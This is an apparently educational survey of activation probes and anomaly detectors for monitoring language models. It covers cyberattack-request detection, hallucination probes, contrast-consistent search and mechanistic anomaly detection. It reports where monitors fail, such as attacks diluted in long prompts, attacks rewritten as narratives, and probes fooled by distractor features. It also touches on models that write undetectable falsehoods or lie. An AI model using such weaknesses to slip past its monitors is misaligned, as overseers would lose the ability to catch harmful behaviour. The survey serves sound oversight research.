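A probe can read a single token, usually the last, or score every token and pool the scores. Taking the mean is the simplest option. For a text of n tokens with activations h₁ to hₙ,

s = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ

Suppose harmless tokens each score −1 and a request for help with a cyberattack consists of ten tokens that each score 5. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the mean score is 2, well above zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9999, almost the same as without the request.

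Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed a moving average in 2025 to deal with long texts. At each token, the average e is

eⱼ = α(w·hⱼ + b) + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁

and the text's score is the highest value that e reaches. With α = 0.5, the ten tokens of the request lift e from −1 to 2, then 3.5, then 4.25 and so on towards 5, however long the prompt is. The disadvantage is that one stray harmless token with a score of 5 already lifts e to 2, and a longer text contains more stray tokens.

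An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. It has a second vector q and computes

s = Σ exp(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hⱼ)

so that tokens with a large q·hⱼ dominate the average of the token scores v·hⱼ. Because the weights themselves depend on the activations, this is no longer a linear probe.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these methods on a realistic task, recognising prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They read activations from a middle layer and trained mainly on short prompts, with some conversations of several turns. They deliberately chose test prompts that differed from the training data. The long ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code. They set the threshold on short prompts and gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten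 times the weight of a missed attack. The table compares their error rates, in percent, with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The probe with windows is an attention probe that computes its weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

| | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | Attention with windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
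| Missed: short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| False alarms: long coding prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
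| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Weighted error | 6.2 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Both linear probes did about equally well on short attacks. The probe that takes the mean failed on long prompts, conversations and jailbreaks (prompts altered to get past a model's safeguards). The moving-average probe caught nearly all of these, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues train the two probes in the same way, so the difference comes from pooling. Taking the mean dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. The moving-average probe takes a maximum, which tends to rise with the length of any text, so a threshold set on short prompts is too low for long ones. Its low miss rates therefore partly reflect its tendency to flag harmless text as well.

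Averaging within short windows avoided most of both problems on long prompts, but it missed 42.5% of attacks rewritten as narratives. An ordinary attention probe also worked on long prompts once Kramár and colleagues trained it on them, but this training took 22 times as much compute. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design reduced the weighted error 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 random starting points typically did.

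When McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect high-stakes conversations, mean pooling was among the best methods, only slightly behind attention. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context, so probes that used every token did well, and a probe that used only the last token did consistently badly. Probes based on a maximum came close on one medical dataset, perhaps because specific words marked its high-stakes cases. The best pooling method therefore depends on whether the evidence for a property is spread over a text or confined to a few tokens.

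### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

Probes need little extra computation because they reuse the monitored model's activations. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than monitors that are language models themselves. Kramár and colleagues put the reduction at more than 10,000-fold.

On six datasets that differed from the training data, the high-stakes probes had about the same AUROC as fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 70% of that probe's flags would be false. Results in use could be worse, because McKenzie and colleagues had removed ambiguous conversations from the test data too, but adding as few as 32 labelled examples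 from the setting where the probe would be used improved it.

False alarms do less harm if a flag only triggers a second check. A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and a language model for the rest. With two thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, the rule is

- s ≤ τ₁: treat as harmless
- τ₁ < s < τ₂: let the language model decide
- s ≥ τ₂: treat as harmful

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower weighted error than either alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every prompt. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. The ranking of single methods is also uncertain. The paper's text places one probe above all the language models, but its results table lists a weighted error of 2.50% for that probe,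 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has since put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini.

McKenzie and colleagues instead rank all conversations by probe score, send those closest to the median to the language model, and average its score with the probe's. This worked better than either method alone for the same amount of computation. It helped even when the language model was small and performed worse than the probe on its own, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

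### Does one direction carry the signal?

None of these results show what the probe detects in the activations. For hallucinations, Lee and colleagues propose that the signal is "overwhelmingly dominated" by δ, the direction between the average activations for factual and hallucinated answers. They recorded the activations of three models on teacher-forced text from three datasets of such answers, then limited what the classifier could use.

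| Information available to the classifier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| All coordinates, with penalty | 0.952 |
| All coordinates, without penalty | 0.928 |
| δ and four further directions | 0.891 |
| δ alone | 0.834 |
| Everything except δ | 0.499 |

Deleting δ would reduce detection to guessing for any property that a linear probe can read, so the last row doesn't show that one direction out of about 4,000 carried the whole signal. Deleting δ gives both groups the same average, and when the averages are equal, the w that minimises L is zero. Logistic regression then finds no signal, however many directions had carried it. In the example with six texts, deleting δ = (2, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, which is 1, 3 and 5 in both groups. The groups become identical, although δ alone had an AUROC of only 0.78 and the full probe had 1.0.

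The score for δ alone is more informative. At 0.834 it recovers about three quarters of the full probe's advantage over guessing, which is a large share but far from all. A probe on 100 coordinates picked at random did as well, with 0.840, so the signal is spread widely over the activation. Most of what δ misses comes from variation that both groups share, as in the example. A classical correction for this is Fisher's linear discriminant,

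w = Σ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together within each group. With a method that keeps the estimate of Σ stable, this reached 0.920. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network changed the AUROC by at most 0.002 in any of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The experiments therefore support the claim that a linear probe is enough for this kind of data, though the probe needs many more directions than δ.

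The δ direction also changes with the data. The average cosine similarity between datasets was only 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding. Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination with its own geometry. In support, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found a similarity of 0.85 between the halves' directions. But the halves also share a format and labelling method, so the high similarity could equally well mean that each probe partly reads the style of its dataset.

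A probe fitted on supplied text may fail on text the model writes itself, which is where a monitor would have to catch hallucinations. In a small test by Lee and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and TruthfulQA, probing supplied answers gave an AUROC of 0.943. When they used the δ from those answers to score answers the model had written, the AUROC was 0.477. The δ computed from the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the first.

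### Control tasks

A linear classifier with 4,096 coordinates can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 training texts. Researchers therefore report accuracy on held-out texts, but even this can mislead. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 as a check. A control task keeps the inputs but replaces the real labels with random ones that follow a fixed rule. For example, a coin toss could assign each city to group A or group B, and every statement about Paris would then get the same label.

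A probe that can tell cities apart can do well on the control task by memorising each city's random label, which also gives it the right answer for new statements about the same cities. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe classifies statements as true or false with 90% accuracy and reaches 85% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and much of its success may come from recognising cities. If it reaches 55% on the control task, the 90% is much better evidence that the activations represent something about truth.

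A random-label check can reveal memorisation only if the labels are tied to something that recurs across texts. If each text is labelled independently at random, a probe can learn nothing that carries over to new texts, so it will score about 0.5 on them. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.500 with random labels. This helps to rule out a leak between their training and test data, but it would not reveal memorisation if the labels were independent. They also checked whether answer length could explain their results, and length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.61.

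Control tasks don't reveal confounds such as the formatting differences that let a probe tell kinds of reasoning apart, because a probe that relies on them still does well on the real labels and badly on random ones. To detect a confound, researchers have to build a benchmark in which it varies independently of the real label.

### Does a monitor need the original computation?

One argument for probes is that activations hold traces of how the model arrived at its output, which a reader of the text can't see. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much monitors depend on these traces. The monitors it tests are more powerful than linear probes. Each is an adapter, a small set of trainable changes to the model's weights, which switches on after a conversation has ended. It then answers a yes-or-no question about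 the conversation, using everything the model computed during it.

In the main experiment, four models read people's accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. The prompt contained a hint about which answer the user preferred. The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer, and a second run without the hint supplied the label. The researchers then trained and tested separate monitors on altered versions of each conversation, always with the original labels:

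- a paraphrase of the user's text
- the same text packed into a single message
- the same conversation with an added instruction at the start that describes it as a replay

Each altered version changes what the model computes, so the original activations are no longer available. The monitors had average AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98 on the unaltered conversations. The averages were 0.95 to 0.97 with the text in a single message or with the added instruction, and 0.87 to 0.91 with paraphrases. Across this task and another about prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that a model retrieves), the original computation always helped, but it raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered version.

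These monitors therefore relied mostly on information that the model can recover by rereading the conversation. The original computation mattered more for borderline cases, in which the model's answer without the hint depended on the question's phrasing. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but the ones with access to the original computation did best in all four models, often by a comparatively large margin. The experiment has a narrow scope, since the models chose between two one-word answers and could not write out any reasoning first.

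When a probe is meant to detect a property of the text, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, it matters little whether the probe detects the request or the model's reaction to it. The distinction matters a great deal for a state that the text doesn't show, because the probe may detect only the kind of text in which the state tends to occur.

### When the probe and the answer move together

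Researchers can use role-play to test whether a truth probe reads something the model uses. A model that says the Earth orbits the Sun will say the Sun orbits the Earth when it plays Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use truth probes in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* to study whether playing a role changes only the model's output or also what it represents as true.

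Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, gave models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families the role of a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 3–6% of a set of falsehoods from that period true without the role and 41–89% with it. The role also shifted the truth probes towards "true". Taken alone, this looks as if the models' beliefs changed along with their answers, and the probes read those beliefs.

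Ghosh then deleted the truth directions from the activations. If the role worked by changing what those directions represent, deleting them should have removed most of its effect, but it removed only 0–13%. A second probe, fitted at the position where the model gives its answer, correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Ghosh concludes that the role changes the answer through some other feature of the activations. He is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism. A second copy of the truth information elsewhere in the activations could also have survived the deletion.

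Lee and colleagues found more evidence that the model uses δ in their own intervention. Pushing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B further along δ made its multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA less truthful, and removing δ made them more truthful. This evidence comes from one model and one dataset of ordinary questions without a role. Whether a model uses a direction can depend on the situation, so the result doesn't settle whether it uses δ in role-play.

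The persona a model adopts can also change how it encodes a property. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* fits directions for traits such as assertiveness while a model acts as its usual assistant, and then under other personas. The same trait had a different direction under each persona, and these differences corresponded to how well the probes worked. A probe fitted on the usual assistant may therefore become less accurate when a user asks the model to play someone else.

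## Can a probe be found without labels?

Training a supervised probe requires someone who can tell which training texts have the state, and there may be no such person in the cases where a detector would help most. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may learn to write falsehoods the raters can't recognise. If the same raters label the data for a truth probe, the probe will learn their mistakes too.

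Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. In easy-to-hard generalisation, they fit a probe on questions that people can label reliably, such as which of two numbers is larger, and hope it also works on hard ones. In unsupervised elicitation, they use no correct answers and rely on logical relations between statements or on the model's own judgments.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues' method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from the fact that a clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers. It has four steps:

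1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in this contrast pair is true, but nobody has to know which.
2. Run the model over both texts and store the last token's activation for each, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each h⁺, and the average of all the "No" activations from each h⁻.
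4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ or p⁻, by minimising a loss that contains no labels.

The third step matters because the two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Without it, a probe could give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, which would satisfy the loss perfectly while ignoring the questions. For one pair, the loss is

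L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

and CCS averages it over all pairs. The first term is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence term, which is zero when the probe rules out one of the answers completely.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
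| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows show why the loss needs both terms. A probe could minimize the consistency term alone by outputting 0.5 for every text, and the confidence term alone by outputting 0 (false) for every text. CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 in the first row.

The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS can sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could identify the "yes" group without labels, since joining a true claim and a false one with "and" makes a false claim. In their tests, they instead took whichever assignment was more accurate. This uses the test labels and means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

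The researchers tested CCS on ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers moved the threshold so that half the answers fell on each side. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector needs to stay accurate in this way when a model's answers get worse, but the evidence comes from a single model, because the prompt failed to mislead most of the others.

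A simpler method uses principal component analysis (PCA) instead of a loss. It takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. If truth is the largest difference left after normalisation, questions whose answer is "yes" will lie towards one end of that direction and the others towards the opposite end. Burns and colleagues found that this often works and concluded that truth tends to be prominent in a model's activations. The result also suggests that CCS may work largely because of that prominence, and less because of the logic in its loss.

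### The objection that other features fit equally well

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this suspicion into a proof. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other feature that divides the questions into two groups. Let f be 1 for the questions in one group and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. Its loss is

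(f − f)² + min(f, 1 − f)² = 0

whatever f stands for. It could be whether the question mentions an animal. They also prove that, for any existing probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that produces that classification. One way to see this is to swap p⁺ and p⁻ in the first row of the table. The loss remains 0.05, but the answer changes from 0.85 to 0.15, and a probe could make this swap for any set of questions.

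The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe might be unable to compute them from real activations. To test this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added the word "banana" to both texts in half of the contrast pairs and "shed" to both texts in the other half. CCS and PCA then often separated banana from shed instead of true from false. The probe must have found a direction that responds to "banana" in opposite ways depending on whether the answer is "Yes" or "No", because an effect that was the same in both texts would cancel out when the method compared them. The activations therefore evidently contain such combinations of word and answer.

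A less artificial version of the experiment included a character's opinion in the prompt. CCS tended to predict the opinion instead of the truth, especially when the prompt emphasised the opinion. Instructing the model to imagine that it was a very literal professor made CCS much more accurate on TruthfulQA, but a user without labels could not know which prompt to choose. However, an attempt to show that CCS picks up the mistaken beliefs of a political camp failed, producing only inconsistent, inaccurate probes.

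Burns and colleagues expected few features in a language model other than truth to satisfy the loss, though they did not claim that none would. They also found that CCS probes transferred between unrelated tasks. This makes some alternatives less likely, such as a probe for "banana", which would not transfer. It does not single out truth, because a probe for what most people would say might also transfer.

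Another reply is to remove the distracting feature. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito and colleagues (2024) observe that normalisation removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. Their method groups similar contrast pairs, then normalises each group separately. If all the banana pairs fall into one group, "banana" has roughly the same effect on each of them, so subtracting the group's average removes it. But if the groups happened to match the answers to the questions, the same step would remove the information about truth.

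Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, instead add a check after fitting an ordinary CCS probe. Their Polarity-Aware CCS takes a safe statement and a harmful one that contradicts it, such as a claim that women are effective leaders and its negation, and adds "Yes" and "No" to each. With p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement and q⁺ and q⁻ for those on the harmful one, the contradiction index is

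CI = p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

It is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements. For example, if p⁺ = 0.92 and q⁺ = 0.14, and the probabilities for "No" make up the rest, the index is about 0.20. With p⁺ = 0.85 and q⁺ = 0.88 it is about 0.77. A second measure, polar consistency, is

PC = ±½[(p⁺ − q⁻)² + (p⁻ − q⁺)²]

It is zero when accepting one statement exactly matches rejecting the other, and negative when the probe scores the safe statement higher with one ending and the harmful statement higher with the other ending.

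Sadiekh and colleagues applied the check to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. The probes responded to the negation, since replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the two measures by about 0.3 on average in the larger models, while switching to a dataset that also contained rephrased pairs changed them by less than 0.1.

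Even in the layers that separated the statements well, the median contradiction index was 0.41. A probe that always answers 0.5 would have an index of 0.50, so these probes were only a little more coherent than one with no information. The check also can't show that a probe detects truth, because adding "not" to a statement can change whether it is harmful as well as whether it is true.

### Testing the methods under harder conditions

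Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests were too easy. The usual datasets contain no feature more prominent than truth, have equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions the model can answer. The researchers, who were at Anthropic and in two of its partner and fellowship programmes, built datasets that lack each of these advantages. They used them to test CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe trained on comparisons of numbers. They also tested prompting methods, including one in which a model labels examples, then labels them again with the first labels in its prompt. For comparison, they ran randomly chosen probes and, as an upper limit, probes and prompts with correct labels. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

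To create a feature that competed with correctness, the researchers used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They picked one solution from each pair at random and said that a character agreed with it, added punctuation, or changed its tense. The methods' accuracy fell most when the added feature was most prominent to the model. The researchers also used two datasets in which features compete naturally. In LIAR, a collection of political claims, a statement's political leaning was more prominent than its accuracy. In Civil Comments, toxicity was more prominent than other kinds of incivility. Most methods found the more prominent feature even when the prompt clearly asked for the other one.

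The second challenge was an imbalanced training set. Anyone looking for malicious computer commands, for example, will have mostly harmless ones to train on. This hurts a method like PCA because it reduces the variance along the truth axis. Suppose truth adds 1 to the difference within a pair when the commands are safe and subtracts 1 when they are malicious. With equal numbers of each, the variance along the truth axis is 1. If 99% of the commands are safe, it falls to 4 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04, and if all of them are safe it is 0, so PCA will probably pick a different axis. On real command sequences, the unsupervised methods did badly even with balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as the length of the answer, and imbalance often made them worse.

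For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions scores in the middle, but many methods gave them scores at least as confident as those for the maths. Some unsupervised probes had learned to distinguish maths from politics. The repeated-prompting method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

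Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes and adding the CCS loss to the loss on easy labelled questions. Both sometimes helped. For example, a combination of PCA directions avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR, but the same approach failed on Civil Comments. No method consistently did well across the three challenges. These results probably overstate how well the probes work, because the researchers used labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of each unsupervised direction meant "true".

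The tests also have limits, since they left out methods that fine-tune the model and used an unrealistic mixture of maths and politics. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised probes can fail without anyone noticing. If people use one to find illegal behaviour that they would overlook, they have no labels to check whether it is detecting something else.

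### Letting the model supply the labels

The model itself can also supply the labels. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) presents IRIS, a method in which a model checks a statement step by step and then states, as a number, its confidence that the statement is correct. That number serves as a pseudo-label in place of a human label. IRIS then trains a small neural network to predict the pseudo-label from the model's activation at the end of the check. Because pseudo-labels can be wrong, the training mixes each one with the network's own current prediction, which limits the influence of labels that don't fit the general pattern.

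The table gives the percentage accuracy of several methods, all using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. True-False contains simple factual statements, HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and HELM contains continuations of Wikipedia articles by six models. Here, CCS used the same kind of small network instead of a linear probe.

| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
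| CCS | 63.2 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| Asking the model directly | 85.4 | 63.7 | 60.2 |
| Asking it to reason first | 87.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| IRIS | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| SAPLMA, with correct labels | 89.7 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| IRIS activations, with correct labels | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

IRIS did far better than CCS on all three datasets, but on True-False most of that advantage comes from the model's ability to judge the statements when asked. The probe in the last row uses the same activations as IRIS but is trained with labels. Without labels, IRIS loses about 1 percentage point on simple facts, 6 on HaluEval2 and 9 on HELM. The HaluEval2 figures need some caution because IRIS and both supervised probes scored exactly 93.22% on one of its five subjects, so they may all have given nearly every example there the same answer.

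A probe trained on pseudo-labels may learn the model's answers, including its mistakes. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) put the same question in front of every input, such as whether a prompt is malicious, and train a classifier on the model's yes-or-no answers. On prompts where those answers differed from the dataset's labels, the classifier's output matched the model's answer 69% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Gemma-2-9B. They call the method unsupervised, although a person writes the question and the model labels every example.

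This dependence on the model's own answers matters for errors that the model repeats in every sample, because the model may confidently approve the same false statement when checking it. It matters even more for lying, because pseudo-labels will be false if the model lies when supplying them, whereas CCS was meant to recover what a model knows without trusting its answers.

### Do contrast pairs contain hidden labels?

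The pairs for contrast-consistent search (CCS) can be built without knowing the answers, by adding "Yes" and "No" to each question. For a concept such as deception, someone has to write one sentence that expresses the concept and a similar one that doesn't, and deciding which sentences qualify is a form of labelling.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses pairs of this kind to trace how a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. It covers 17 concepts, with about 250 pairs each, and keeps a pair only if several language models agreed on its label. The direction at each layer is the difference of means. Across 29 models, the directions at the start and end of a stretch of layers in which a concept takes shape had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. Directions estimated from separate halves of the pairs at the same layer usually had a similarity of about 0.97, so noise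 probably explains little of the change.

The map records these directions and the layer just after each stretch, where Henry expected the direction to have settled. In 69% of comparisons, deleting the direction at that layer weakened the separation between the two kinds of sentence more than deleting it at the layer of strongest separation. But when the comparison was with other layers at a similar depth, the figure was 53%, close to chance. The advantage therefore seems to come from the layer's depth and not from whether the direction has settled.

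Henry describes the difference of means as unsupervised, but like logistic regression, it needs to know which sentence in each pair expresses the concept. Henry compares the two methods on 102 combinations of model and concept. The mean AUROC was 0.965 for the difference of means and 0.998 for logistic regression, but the median gap was 0.008. Logistic regression added 0.002 in the 54 combinations where the difference of means reached 0.99, and 0.119 in the 22 where it fell below 0.95. The comparison shows how much AUROC is lost by using the labels in a simpler way, and doesn't test a probe found without labels.

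Henry's comparison with PCA comes closer to that. With d for the difference between the two activations in a pair and μ for the average of d, this version of PCA doesn't subtract the average first. It finds the main axis of

average of ddᵀ = Cov(d) + μμᵀ

where Cov(d) is the covariance matrix of the differences. Swapping the sentences in a pair turns d into −d and leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so PCA would find the same axis even if nobody recorded which sentence expressed the concept. Labels would only be needed to decide which end of the axis is which. At the layers the maps select, PCA's AUROC was on average only 0.007 below that of the difference of means. For well-matched pairs, then, most of the human or model judgment goes into choosing the pairs, and little is left for the labels within them to add.

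PCA did much worse in some cases than the average suggests. In 26 of the 204 comparisons, which covered all the combinations and two choices of layer, the two methods found clearly different directions, and PCA's AUROC was 0.139 lower on average. In these cases, the pairs differ from one another more in other ways than in the concept, and knowing which sentence is which does matter.

The pairs can also be wrong. Henry found that about 72% of the pairs for one concept had reversed labels, and corrected them. Human raters accepted only about 63% of the deception pairs they checked. They often rejected a pair because the sentence that was supposed to lack deception expressed its opposite instead. Deception was also the only concept on which the scores of both logistic regression and the difference of means fell noticeably, to 0.976 and 0.880 respectively, and Henry suspects that the labels are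 the cause.

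## How do distance, spread and path measures detect a state without labels?

An activation-geometry monitor scores the distance between activations, their spread, or their path across layers. It needs at most a set of examples of ordinary behaviour, whereas contrast pairs are useful only if someone can write two texts that differ in the state to be detected.

### Distance from normal behaviour

The simplest score is the distance between an activation and the average of some trusted examples. Ordinary distance works badly because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by comparing each deviation with the variation that is normal in its direction. With μ for the average of the trusted activations and Σ for their covariance matrix,

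D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Suppose activations had two uncorrelated coordinates, each with an average of 0, and their variances were 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense, but

D(2, 0) = √(2²/4) = 1

D(0, 2) = √(2²/0.25) = 4

The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the average, which is common, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away. If the coordinates are correlated, Σ⁻¹ also makes the distance large for unusual combinations, such as a high value of one coordinate with a low value of another that normally rises with it.

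Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than coordinates has no inverse. Researchers address this by keeping only the directions in which the trusted examples vary, ignoring correlations between coordinates, or mixing the estimate with a simpler matrix.

Paul Christiano proposed using a model's internal processing in this way to oversee it, under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. The overseer doesn't need to know in advance how the model might misbehave. EleutherAI, a research organisation, tested the idea on "quirky" models, which it had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. It gave the detector only easy questions with Alice's name, then tested whether it could pick out Bob's cases among hard questions. In the original 2023 experiments, a simple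 detector had an average AUROC of 0.95.

Because the Mahalanobis distance could have been detecting only the name, EleutherAI introduced sets of Alice-like and Bob-like names, and used different Alice-like names for the trusted examples and the test. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance then had an average AUROC of 0.87, the highest of any method that scores each case as it arrives. Quantum entropy reached 0.94, but it requires the whole unlabelled test set at once. It rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test cases vary most. This helps when the anomalies resemble one another, as they probably do here because Bob always follows the same rule.

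The averages combine very different results. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on most datasets, but it did much worse on science questions, sentiment and natural language inference. The science questions were unintentionally flawed because the correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones, so even an ordinary hard question differed from the trusted examples.

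*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) added results for Llama 3.1 8B. Quantum entropy's average AUROC fell to 0.79 on that model. Outside arithmetic, the detectors' average AUROC was below 0.8 on every dataset and often close to chance. Switching methods seldom helped, because datasets that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others. The detectors did best where the two kinds of case were linearly separable, much the same conditions under which a supervised probe would succeed.

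On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.96 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree and 0.93 on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer, so it must respond to something other than a wrong answer. That could be how the model arrives at its answer or a feature the model uses to sort the names into two groups.

### Spread among answers or tokens

EigenScore combines activations with repeated sampling. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sample ten answers to a question and store the activation of each answer's last token at the middle layer. They subtract from each of these vectors the mean of its own coordinates, then compute the products of every pair of vectors. This gives a 10 × 10 matrix Σ, which they call the covariance matrix of the answers. With K for the number of answers and λᵢ for the eigenvalues of Σ + αI,

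EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

An eigenvalue measures how much the vectors extend along one of the matrix's main directions. If the answers are nearly identical, one eigenvalue is large and the others are close to zero, so their logarithms are strongly negative. The small number α, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.001, keeps these logarithms finite.

In an idealised example, every vector has length 1, answers with the same meaning have identical vectors, and answers with different meanings have perpendicular ones. The table compares EigenScore with semantic entropy, using natural logarithms for both.

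| Ten answers | Eigenvalues before adding α | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 10, and nine zeros | −5.99 | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 9, 1, and eight zeros | −5.31 | 0.33 |
| Five of one, five of another | 5, 5, and eight zeros | −5.20 | 0.69 |
| All different | ten ones | 0.00 | 2.30 |

Both scores rise as the answers diverge, but in this example EigenScore depends almost entirely on the number of different meanings and hardly at all on how evenly the answers are divided among them. In practice, activations differ by degrees, so two related answers raise EigenScore less than two unrelated ones. EigenScore needs no separate model to decide which answers mean the same thing, as long as answers with the same meaning have similar activations.

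Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. Its AUROC exceeded that of a word-overlap measure by up to 5.6 percentage points on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and by up to 8.9 points on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the average token probability performed best.

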